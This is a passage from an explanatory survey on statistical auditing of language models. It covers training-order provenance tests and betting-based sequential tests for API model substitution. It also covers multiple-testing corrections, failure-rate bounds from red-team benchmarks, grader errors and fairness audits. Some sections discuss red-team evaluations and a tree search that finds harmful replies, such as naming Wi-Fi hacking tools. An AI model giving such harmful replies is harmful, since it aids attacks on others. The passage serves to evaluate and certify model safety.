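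For larger models, Kuditipudi and colleagues used three existing versions of OLMo 2 whose last 50 billion training tokens came in different orders. They generated 640 tokens with one version and compared it with the other two. For the 7-billion-parameter model, their reported median p-value of 0.0014 greatly overstates the evidence. With only two versions for comparison, a permutation p-value cannot be below 1/3. The reported value comes from a normal approximation that treats a standard deviation estimated from two values as known. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises the p-value to about 0.12, even if the scores are normally distributed. A permutation p-value of 0.001 would require 999 retrained copies.

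### What Alice must have recorded

Alice needs her training data and a record of the order in which her model saw it. She doesn't have to plant anything in the model or keep the test secret, so she can test for derivatives of a model she trained years ago if she kept the logs. As with a canary, she also needs evidence that the record existed before she could query Bob's model. Otherwise, she could sort the passages by the scores Bob's model gives them and present the result as her training order.

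The test requires that the training data was shuffled randomly. Many developers train in phases and save certain kinds of data, such as mathematics, for the end. An independent model may predict that material better, which would produce a correlation with training time. Alice must therefore test the order within a single phase. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that she reveal only part of her data, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, if she does not want to disclose all of it.

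### What a correlation proves

A rejection certifies that Bob's model depends on Alice's training order. The usual explanation is that Bob started from her weights, but the Pythia family shows that separately trained models can also depend on the same order. Its developers trained models of several sizes separately on the same data in the same order. The models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters all correlate strongly with that order, although none derives from another. If Alice has published her order, Bob could claim that he trained a new model on her data in that order.

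The test can also distinguish a model's derivative from another model fine-tuned from the same base. If Alice and Bob both fine-tuned Llama, their models may be very similar, but Bob's will not correlate with the order in which Alice shuffled her fine-tuning data.

The training-order test does not seem to help with distillation, where Bob trains on the replies of Alice's model without having its weights. Potts reports that pilot experiments found a signal only when the student trained on an enormous number of replies, possibly as many tokens as the teacher's own training data. The test is therefore unlikely to settle disputes like the one in which OpenAI accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A watermark in the teacher's replies is more promising for such cases.

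## What happens to the guarantee when an auditor looks repeatedly, adapts or runs many tests?

An ordinary p-value limits the false-positive rate of one test that the auditor planned before seeing the data. Real audits rarely meet these conditions. Queries cost money, so auditors check the results as they arrive and stop when the evidence looks strong. They also drop uninformative prompts and may test dozens of providers.

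### Checking as the data arrive

Suppose an auditor plans 500 queries to an API, runs a test at the 5% level after every 100, and stops at the first significant result. If the null hypothesis is true, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. These five tests share data, so the actual rate is lower, about 14% according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). It rises to 19% with ten tests and 37% with a hundred. If the auditor keeps testing indefinitely as data accumulate, the probability of a false alarm approaches 100%.

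Statisticians have warned against this since at least the 1940s, and one called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion", but the practice is still common. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

Pocock's method uses a stricter significance level at every look. Testing at 1.58% on each of five looks, or 1.06% on each of ten, keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock used as an illustration, the fifth look gave a p-value of about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test but not under this rule. The guarantee holds only if the auditor fixes the number of looks in advance, so adding a sixth because the fifth was close breaks it.

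### Why a gambler can stop at any time

Betting removes that restriction. The auditor's money forms a test martingale: it starts at one dollar, never falls below zero, and, if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value after the next bet equals its present value, whatever has happened so far. An auditor builds one like this:

1. Before each reply, the auditor assigns a payout to every possible reply. No payout is negative, and the payouts average 1 under the null hypothesis.
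2. The reply arrives, and the auditor multiplies the money by its payout.
3. The auditor either stops or chooses the next payouts, using anything learned so far.

Suppose an auditor starts with $1 and bets on the coin-flipping model from the first section, with payouts of 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. If the API serves the advertised model, the auditor has $2.25, $0.75, $0.75 or $0.25 after two replies, with equal probability, for an average of $1. If the auditor instead quits whenever the first reply is heads, the final amount is $1.50 half the time, $0.75 a quarter of the time and $0.25 a quarter of the time, which still averages $1. Quitting early can't change the average, because the skipped bets would have gained nothing on average.

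The limit on false positives, known as Ville's inequality, follows from this. Suppose the auditor stops on reaching 1/*a* dollars, or after *n* replies if that never happens. Let *p* be the probability of reaching 1/*a* dollars when the null hypothesis is true. Those cases contribute at least *p*/*a* to the average final amount, and the other cases contribute at least zero. The average is 1, so *p*/*a* is at most 1 and *p* is at most *a*. This bound doesn't depend on *n*, so it holds however long the auditor is prepared to continue.

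Suppose the replies are two heads, a tail, four heads, another tail and then five heads. The money rises to $2.25, drops to $1.13, climbs to $5.70, falls to $2.85 and reaches $21.62 at the thirteenth reply. The auditor can reject at the 5% level, even though they checked the total thirteen times and had no plan for when to stop.

### Betting on replies whose odds nobody can calculate

The payouts for a coin are easy to set because the odds are known. An auditor who can only sample text from a reference model doesn't know the odds of each reply, but can still make a fair bet. Bortolato uses the e-value from SLICE, with *M* reference replies to the API's prompt in place of the ten simulated replies.

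If *X* is the API's reply, Y₁ to Y_M are the reference replies and *T* is a positive scoring function, the payout is

E = (M + 1) × T(X) / (T(X) + T(Y₁) + … + T(Y_M)).

This is M + 1 times the API's share of the total score. If the API serves the reference model, its expected value is 1. The M + 1 replies are then exchangeable, so their shares all have the same expected value. Since the shares add up to 1, that value is 1/(M + 1), and multiplying it by M + 1 gives 1.

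Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, and a reply scores 2 if it is "blue" and 1 otherwise. The API replies "blue", and two of the eight reference replies are also "blue". The nine scores add up to 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, so the payout is 9 × 2/12 = 1.5. If the API had replied "green", the payout would have been 9 × 1/11, or about 0.82.

The best score is the ratio of a reply's probability under the API's actual model to its probability under the reference model. A classifier can estimate this ratio from earlier replies. In a simulation without language models, Bortolato tested using the estimate directly as the payout. A cautious classifier gave false alarms in 10% of runs and an overfitted one in 59%, because errors in the estimated ratio pushed the average payout above 1. With the normalised bet, both classifiers gave false alarms in about 3% of runs, though the overfitted one was slower to detect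 real differences.

Using few reference replies also reduces power but leaves the false-positive guarantee intact. When the API differs slightly from the reference, using *M* replies preserves a fraction M/(M + 1) of the speed at which evidence could grow, which is 89% for eight replies and half for one.

### Choosing prompts from earlier results

The proof treats the prompt as given, so it applies to whichever prompt the auditor picks. The auditor can use all earlier replies and winnings to decide what to ask next, and only has to fix the prompt and the scoring function before seeing the new reply.

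The reference model must answer the same prompt as the API, because otherwise the replies would not be exchangeable even if the API were honest. Suppose there are four prompts with entirely different kinds of answer, and the auditor asks the API only for colours but draws the reference replies equally from all four prompts. If the score is high for colours and almost zero for everything else, the API's reply scores about four times the average. With many reference replies, the money then roughly quadruples at each query and passes $20 at the third, even though the API is honest. This explains why Bortolato's test raised a false alarm in every run with mismatched prompts.

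In Bortolato's audit, the provider advertised a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 8-bit weights. The substitutes were 4-bit and 3-bit versions of it and a smaller Qwen model. The prompts asked for random digits, a number from 1 to 100, a colour or six coin flips. The models generated the replies, but Bortolato simulated the provider's decisions about when to use a substitute. The adaptive auditor favoured prompts that had worked well so far and gave a bonus to those it had rarely tried.

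With prompts drawn at random, each of the five scoring methods raised false alarms in at most 5.3% of runs, within simulation error of the 5% limit. With adaptive prompts, the highest rate was 3.3%.

Adaptive prompts reduced the typical number of queries needed to detect a substitution by up to 61%, from 59 to 23. This largest reduction occurred when the smaller model answered half the colour and number requests and the auditor had prepared a score from samples of a suspected substitute. For the same substitution, Bortolato's default method, which learns its score during the audit, went from 77 queries to 52.

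A score prepared in advance can fail if the auditor suspects the wrong change. In another scenario, the provider made the advertised model's common replies more common, as a lower temperature would. The prepared score never detected this, but the three methods that learned during the audit always did, typically within 78 to 130 queries. Splitting the initial dollar between a prepared score and a learned one detected this change after 95 queries, and was nearly as fast as the better of the two when there was a substitute model.

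Zhang and colleagues added a betting version to IRIS, their test based on unusual random replies. When 30% of queries went to a substitute, this version stopped after an average of 28 queries if the substitute was a smaller model from the same family and 68 if it was a different model. It flagged 0.45% of streams with no substitution, far below the permitted 5%. When only the temperature differed, it detected the change in less than 1% of 200-query runs.

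Auditors who search for a model's weak spots also adapt, moving to new topics as failures appear. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that the model reaches a required success rate in every group of prompts above a certain size. The auditor picks a group, draws a prompt from it at random and bets that the model will fail.

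If the required rate is 90% and the auditor bets on 80%, a failure multiplies the money by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and a success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. In any group where the model succeeds at least 90% of the time, the average multiplier is at most 1, so switching between groups doesn't break the false-positive guarantee. Five failures in a row turn $1 into $32. The auditor can then certify that some group falls below 90%, although not which one if the failures came from different groups. Picking the hardest prompts within a group by hand would break the guarantee, because the required rate is an average over the group.

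### Detecting a watermark as the text appears

A platform may want to detect watermarked text while a model is still generating it. Two papers from 2026 apply betting to the Gumbel-type watermark, whose detector recovers a random number *U* for each token.

Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, give an especially simple bet. With Z = −ln(1 − U), the payout for each token is

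(1 − λ)e^(λZ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Because *Z* is exponential with mean 1 in unmarked text, e^(λZ) averages 1/(1 − λ) and the payout averages 1. After *t* tokens whose *Z* values add up to *S*, the detector has (1 − λ)^t × e^(λS) dollars. It has to store only that amount, and not the earlier text.

Suppose λ is 0.375 and the tokens average 1.6. The money passes $20 after 24 tokens and $1 million after 107. After 100 tokens it is about $440,000, enough to reject at a level of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. The fixed-length test described earlier gives stronger evidence from the same total, with a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

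The best λ depends on how predictable the text is, which the detector doesn't know beforehand. Luo and colleagues propose estimating it from earlier tokens or splitting the money across several values. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) instead learn the shape of the payout from the *U* values seen so far in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*. The false-positive guarantee holds for all of these choices because each payout rule uses only past data.

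Sequential detection also helps when someone edits only the end of a text. The unedited beginning may already have pushed the accumulated evidence over the threshold, and a later drop in that evidence doesn't cancel the rejection.

Betting doesn't solve the problem of repeated phrases, so the detector must still score each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once.

### Accusing several providers

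Testing many providers creates a similar problem even if the auditor looks at each one only once. If 31 endpoints are all honest and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the auditor should expect about 1.6 false flags. If the tests are independent, there is an 80% chance of at least one. False flags at this rate can't explain the 11 endpoints that Gao and colleagues flagged under a stricter rule. But in a simple audit with 11 flags, one or two could easily be mistakes, and the auditor couldn't tell which from the flags alone.

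With the Bonferroni correction, an auditor tests each of *m* providers at the level *a*/*m*, which is 0.0016 for 31 providers at an overall 5%. The chance of accusing at least one honest provider is then at most 5%, because the chances of each false accusation add up to no more than that. This holds however the tests depend on one another. In the betting version of the test, a gambler who starts with $1 must reach $620 instead of $20 before the auditor accuses a provider.

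The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, described earlier for membership inference, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accusations that are false. Suppose 11 of the 31 p-values are at most 0.017, and six of those are below 0.0016. The auditor would accuse six providers under Bonferroni but all 11 under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the eleventh-smallest p-value is below 0.05 × 11/31, or 0.0177.

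The longer list has a weaker guarantee. Over many such audits, false accusations would make up at most 5% of a list on average, but a particular list of 11 could contain three. The 5% is also not each accused provider's chance of being innocent, since the evidence is weaker against providers near the threshold than against those at the top. Controlling the false discovery rate is suitable for deciding which providers to investigate further, but Bonferroni is better for public accusations, where each false one could damage a company's reputation.

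A provider's chances of being flagged also depend on the other cases on the list. Suppose a provider has the lowest p-value among 31 endpoints. To be flagged, it might need a p-value of at most 0.05 × 1/31, or about 0.0016. If the auditor then adds 20 endpoints that are obviously serving the wrong model, and the provider ranks just below them, it is twenty-first of 51 and its threshold rises to 0.05 × 21/51, or about 0.02.

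The usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg also requires the p-values to be independent or to have a particular form of positive dependence. Audits that reuse the same reference replies may not satisfy this. A version for e-values, called e-BH, works under any dependence. The auditor finds the largest *k* for which the *k* highest e-values are all at least *m*/(*ak*), where *m* is the number of providers tested and *a* is the target false discovery rate, and accuses those *k* providers. Accusing 11 of 31 providers at *a* = 0.05 requires each of the 11 to have an e-value of at least about 56.

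Leaderboards also combine repeated looks with multiple comparisons. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined the standings 200 times. Ranking methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

Khosravi and Huo run a separate bet for each claim that one model is better than another, so six models need 30 bets. The Bonferroni correction would require a bet to reach $600 before certifying its claim. Khosravi and Huo instead consider every possible ranking, including ties, and discard a ranking when the bets that should lose if it were correct average at least $20. They report only the claims on which all remaining rankings agree. This certifies every claim Bonferroni would and sometimes more. The evaluator may check the results after every question, but must choose the models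 in advance and must not select questions based on the results.

### Tests that nobody reports

All these corrections depend on knowing how many tests the auditor ran. Suppose an auditor tries 20 scoring functions on an honest API and reports only the one with the lowest p-value. If the tests are independent, the reported p-value has a 64% chance of being below 0.05. Each test is valid on its own, and a reader who sees only the reported one cannot detect the problem. Selecting the most damning set of prompts or the most favourable benchmark has the same effect. The same problem arises if 20 teams test the same provider and only the team with a positive result publishes.

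Betting does not protect against this either. An auditor who loses the first dollar can start again with another, but must count both. If the tenth attempt reaches $20, the auditor has turned $10 into at most a little over $20, an e-value of about 2, which is very weak evidence. The auditor may also stop using a prompt that has lost money, but must still count the bets already made on it.

An auditor can legitimately try several approaches if they report everything. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, no matter how they depend on one another, so the auditor can split the initial dollar equally among 20 scoring functions and reject when the total reaches $20. A single scoring function is enough if it multiplies its five cents by 400.

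For p-values, the auditor can correct for all 20 tests or name the main one beforehand. Pocock similarly advised that trials measuring several outcomes, such as survival and tumour shrinkage, should give one of them primary importance and use the rest as an informal check.

A dated public plan lets others verify that the auditor did this. It should list the providers, prompts, scoring rule, threshold and grounds for excluding data, or the rule for choosing them during the audit. Because of such a plan, Desyatirikov did not report a watermark in Claude despite a p-value of 0.0005.

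## What can be certified about how often a model succeeds or fails?

The auditor in the first section could certify a failure rate below 1% after testing 300 randomly drawn prompts and seeing no failures. The same calculation also works when there are some failures, and an auditor can use it to certify that a model often succeeds.

### Exact bounds from a count

Suppose an auditor draws *n* prompts at random and the model fails on *k* of them. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, published in 1934, is the failure rate U at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly γ:

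Σ C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = γ, summed over i from 0 to k.

γ is the permitted probability of error, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. The upper limit U falls below the true rate only if the observed count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that low or lower is less than γ. With γ = 0.05, the auditor therefore reports a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time, regardless of the true rate or the number of prompts.

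Similarly, the lower bound on a success rate is the rate L at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of successes is γ. If a model solves 45 of 50 randomly drawn tasks, L is 80.1%, so the auditor can certify that it would solve more than 80% of the tasks in that population. One success in 50 gives an L of only 0.1%, but even that rate may matter for a capability such as writing a working cyberattack. A low number of successes doesn't certify that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt might have produced more.

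### When nothing goes wrong

With no failures, the sum has a single term, (1 − U)ⁿ = γ, so

U = 1 − γ^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives −ln(1 − U) = −ln(γ)/n. For small U, the left side is about U. When γ = 0.05, the right side is about 2.996/n, so U is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, U is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

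The table shows how often a model with a given true failure rate would complete a test without a failure. The last column gives the number of failure-free trials that would certify, with 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is below the given rate.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 299 |
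| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would show no failures 73.1% of the time. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so none is large enough to certify a failure rate below 0.1%, but seven are large enough to certify one below 1%.

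Zero failures on the 520 prompts is also weak evidence that a developer has made a rare failure rarer. A model that fails 0.1% of the time passes all 520 with probability 59%, and one that fails 0.05% of the time does so with probability 77%.

Models that meet the required limit often fail such tests too. A model that fails once in 2,000 prompts meets a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, but it has only a 22% chance of answering 2,995 prompts without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 prompts. To give this model an 80% chance of passing, the auditor would have to plan for about 19,400 prompts and allow up to 12 failures. The auditor must choose the number of prompts in advance.

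### The population behind the prompts

A bound applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions as random draws from an imaginary, infinite population of similar questions. This assumption makes the calculation possible, but people wrote or collected the questions, and nobody can say exactly which population they represent.

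Kaur compared AdvBench and another harmful-request benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. Real attackers' prompts might resemble the benchmarks more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such prompts to check.

Applying a bound from a test to real use requires an assumption about how the prompts in the test differ from those in use. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. If some kind of prompt never appears in the test, a test with no failures puts no limit on how often the model fails in use.

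Human red-teamers usually adapt each prompt to the model's last reply. Kaur points out that a tester who sends a hundred prompts this way has completed only one trial. A second trial requires a different tester to start over, with no shared notes. If ten such campaigns produce no harmful reply, we can certify only that a campaign of this kind succeeds less than 26% of the time.

A few campaigns can still be good evidence if the testers are skilled. Suppose they succeed 90% of the time against a model known to be dangerous. If the tested model were equally dangerous and equally easy to break, two independent campaigns would both fail only 1% of the time. But if the testers also succeed 85% of the time against safe models, a failed campaign does little to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to report both success rates, and notes that laboratories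 almost never report even the rate against dangerous models.

### Related prompts and repeated replies

The binomial formula requires independent trials, but test prompts often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller calculated the standard error of Anthropic models' scores with and without accounting for such groups.

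| Benchmark | What the groups share | Standard error, ignoring groups | Standard error, allowing for groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | A question, in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The number of independent questions that would give the same precision is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

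Safety prompts have the same problem when many of them are variations on a few templates. For groups of *m* prompts whose results have correlation ρ, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came from 52 templates of ten prompts each, and ρ were 0.1, they would count as about 274, and the bound for a clean record would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. This correction is approximate. An exact but more cautious method is to draw the templates at random and count each as one trial, which fails if any of its prompts fails. With 52 clean templates, the bound is 5.6%.

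Repeating a prompt doesn't create new independent trials either. Suppose an auditor draws 100 prompts, collects 50 replies to each and sees no failures. Treating these as 5,000 trials gives a bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. But a model that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest would pass this test 37% of the time, which is the chance that the auditor draws none of the prompts it fails on.

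Repeating each question does help to measure an average score. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More repetitions can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Developers do not always make clear what they counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, which implies a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience.

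### Mistakes by the grader

The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a failure. In large tests, another AI model usually grades the replies, and when failures are rare, even a small error rate can produce more grading mistakes than there are real failures.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies. Among 10,000 replies, about 10 are failures. The grader flags about 9 of them, along with about 100 acceptable replies. The graded failure rate is therefore 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate, while a model that never failed would have a graded rate of 1.00%.

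If *d* is the share of failures the grader catches and *f* is the share of acceptable replies it flags, then

graded rate = d × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, (graded rate − f)/(d − f). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship in a hypothesis test. To certify that the true rate is below a limit *r*, the auditor has to show that the graded rate is below f + (d − f)r. The auditor estimates *d* and *f* from a smaller set of human-labelled replies.

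For a limit of 0.1%, the grader in the example gives a threshold of 1.089%. Even if the auditor knew *d* and *f* exactly, they would need about 82,000 replies for an 80% chance of certifying a model that never fails, compared with 2,995 with a perfect grader. The auditor would also have to know *f* very precisely, because the threshold is only about 0.09 percentage points above it. A thousand labelled acceptable replies would measure *f* to within about 0.6 percentage points.

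*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, so the researchers corrected any measured match rate below 3.2% to zero. With 94 pairs, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

People can recheck the flagged replies and discard the false alarms, which takes little work when there are few flags, but they will not see the failures that the grader missed. If a grader catches a fraction *d* of failures and flags none of 2,995 replies, the rate of failures it can catch is below 0.1%, so the true failure rate is below 0.1% divided by *d*. For a grader that catches a fifth of failures, the limit is 0.5%.

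*Catching One in Five* (2026) found about that level of detection in a grader for AI agents that handle customers' transactions, though it measured the share of failure patterns caught, not of individual failures. It also points out that a graded rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the data, since *d* could otherwise be zero.

### What sequential evaluation saves

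Reliable human labels are expensive, so several methods aim to estimate a model's error rate precisely with fewer of them. *CELEUS* (2026) starts with a large pool of questions and the model's answers. A cheaper model predicts which answers are wrong. The evaluator then picks answers for labelling one at a time, preferring those where the prediction seems least reliable, and uses each label to correct the estimated error rate.

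Suppose there are four answers, and only the first is right. The cheaper model guesses that the first two are right and the last two wrong, which puts the error rate at 50% instead of the true 75%. The evaluator picks one answer to label, choosing the second with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Counting wrong as 1 and right as 0, the evaluator subtracts the guess from the label, divides by the number of answers times the probability of picking that one, and adds the result to the 50%. This adds 1/(4 × 1/2), or 50 percentage points, for the second answer and nothing for the others. The estimate is therefore 100% half the time and 50% half the time, which averages to the true 75%. Poor guesses make individual estimates noisier but don't bias the average.

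Because the average is correct, CELEUS can bet against every possible error rate, as in the previous section, and keep the rates it hasn't won enough to reject. The resulting interval remains valid even if the evaluator stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, lacks this guarantee when it adapts to the data. In one simulation, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time.

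CELEUS needed 3,242 labels to reach an interval five points wide on MMLU, compared with 8,144 for a betting method that chose questions at random without a cheaper model. Across three benchmarks, it needed 54% to 62% fewer labels. It doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the audited model has to answer the whole pool first. For claims about a wider population, the pool must also be large. With the settings in these experiments, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 questions could never give an interval that narrow.

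In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use earlier models' results on the same benchmark to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly, then choose the most informative questions to try to save queries. Wrong predictions widen the confidence interval but don't invalidate it. In their experiments, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the adaptive rules. One reason is that a rule that rarely picks certain questions must bet cautiously, because the correction for such a question can be very large.

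Stopping early helps less when the aim is to certify that failures are rare. To certify a failure rate below 0.1%, an auditor can bet all the money on each reply being clean, so that each clean reply multiplies it by 1/0.999. The starting dollar then grows to $20 after 2,995 clean replies, the same number as in the fixed test, but a single failure loses everything. A more cautious bet, which keeps half the money after a failure, needs about 6,000 clean replies.

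Certifying that a model fails too often can be much quicker. If the auditor bets that the failure rate is 1%, each failure multiplies the auditor's money by 10 and each clean reply multiplies it by 0.991. Two failures in the first 100 replies turn $1 into $41, which is enough to certify that the failure rate exceeds 0.1%.

### A certain lower bound for one prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) consider the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. If this probability is one in ten million, sampling will almost never produce a harmful reply, so their method adds up the probabilities of harmful replies instead.

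A model's possible replies form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of an opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1 give an opening with probability 0.001. If that opening is already harmful, so is every reply that continues it, and the search can add 0.001 to its total. The search covers only a tiny part of the tree, but harmful replies elsewhere can only raise the true probability, so the total is a lower bound that holds with certainty, provided the grader's definition of harm is right.

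One prompt asked a small Llama model for software packages to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and a reply counted as harmful if it named any of three packages. With 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to about 9%. With the same number of tokens, the tree search showed that this probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁸ at one setting. Some of the replies it found also warned that hacking is illegal, so a stricter definition of harm might have excluded them.

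The method needs the probability of each possible next token after any opening the auditor chooses. Nazeri and colleagues also use the model's internal activations to steer the search towards harmful replies, which requires access to the weights. A search without the activations would still give a valid bound, though probably a lower one. The method can certify that a harmful reply is possible but puts no upper limit on its probability, and each result covers a single prompt.

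### Does changing a detail change the answers?

Certifying a difference between two rates usually takes more data than certifying one rate. A test of 299 prompts with no failures can certify that a model fails less than 1% of the time. According to Kaur, if a new version halves a 1% failure rate, an 80% chance of detecting the change requires about 3,679 prompts for each version. Giving both versions the same questions can reduce this number. By Miller's formula, using the same questions halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 (the paper mistakenly prints a reduction of a third).

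An auditor may also want to know whether a model answers differently when a detail of the prompt changes, such as a patient's name. One reply to each version is not enough to tell, because replies to the same prompt also differ. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a permutation test similar to the MMD test for APIs. The auditor collects several replies to each version and measures how similar they are in meaning, using an embedding model that turns each reply into a list of numbers. The effect size measures how much the similarities among replies to the original prompt differ from the similarities between those replies and replies to the changed one. The auditor gets the p-value by shuffling the replies between the two groups.

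The null hypothesis is that the change has no effect on the distribution of replies. In one experiment, an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" preceded a healthcare question. Acting as a comedian or a conference reviewer significantly changed GPT-4's replies, but acting as a child, a robot from the future, or any of the four medical roles did not.

The full experiment covered nine models and eight roles, or 72 tests. Eighteen had p-values below 0.05, compared with about four expected by chance alone. After a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0007, at most two would remain significant.

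A significant result doesn't show that the change matters to a patient. With enough replies, the test will detect a slight change in tone. It may also miss a dangerous difference, since "take 50 mg" and "take 500 mg" can have very similar embeddings. The effect size doesn't show whether the change matters either, because it has no medical meaning, and random variation between samples keeps it above zero even when nothing has changed. For GPT-4, the effect size was 0.22 for the doctor and 0.32 for the comedian.

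In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues decided beforehand which changes should matter. For example, advice about heart disease should change if a patient's cholesterol level moves them into another risk category, but not if only their name changes. An auditor can then check whether a model's answers change only when they should.

### Does the model treat groups unequally?

Suppose a lender's model approves 50.0% of applicants from one group and 50.5% from another. With 100,000 random applicants from each group, the p-value for this difference is about 0.03. With 100 from each group, approval rates of 50% and 60% give a p-value of about 0.16. Only the smaller gap is statistically significant, although the larger one would matter far more to applicants if it were real.

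Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, let the auditor state how large a gap must be to count. Each round, the auditor looks at the decisions for one random applicant from each group, with Y = 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. An auditor who suspects that the model favours group A multiplies the money by

1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B − ε),

where λ is the size of the bet and ε is the tolerated gap. If A's approval rate exceeds B's by no more than ε, the multiplier averages at most 1, so reaching $20 certifies a larger gap at the 5% level. An auditor who doesn't know which group the model favours can split the dollar between two bets, one in each direction.

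The tolerance makes the audit longer. If the approval rates are 60% and 50%, the best constant bet reaches $20 after about 300 pairs of applicants when the tolerance ε is zero, and after about 1,200 when it is five points. Chugg and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the expected number of pairs grows at most in proportion to 1/(gap − ε)². A gap of ten points with a tolerance of nine could therefore take around a hundred times as many pairs as the same gap with no tolerance.

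To certify compliance instead of a violation, the auditor needs the opposite null hypothesis, that the gap is larger than the tolerance. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, test for both outcomes at once and found that audits of models near the tolerance often ran out of queries before reaching either conclusion. They don't claim exact error rates for their stopping thresholds.

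Pitsiorlas and colleagues also tested audits that use the model's numerical scores instead of its decisions. Using scores can shorten an audit, but two groups with the same average score can have different approval rates. Suppose half of group A score 0.9 and half score 0.1, everyone in group B scores 0.5, and the lender approves scores above 0.55. Both groups average 0.5, but the lender approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

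Choosing queries based on earlier replies can reduce the number needed even further. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train small models to imitate the audited model's replies so far. One imitation makes the gap between groups as large as those replies allow, and another as small as possible. The auditor then queries the inputs on which the two disagree most. In a test on hate-speech detection that measured the gap as a difference in AUC, this method needed an average of 144 queries to reduce the error to 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified random sampling.

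This reduces the number of queries needed to estimate the gap, but not the number needed to certify it. The interval between the two imitations contains the true gap only if the small models can imitate the audited model well enough. When the audited model was GPT-4.1 mini, the intervals missed the true gap more often, and Hartmann and colleagues call them an "operational proxy rather than a coverage guarantee" in such cases. They also arrived at the figure of 144 queries by comparing the estimates with a gap they already knew, which an auditor would not know.

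## Which claims can queries not certify, and what would further access add?

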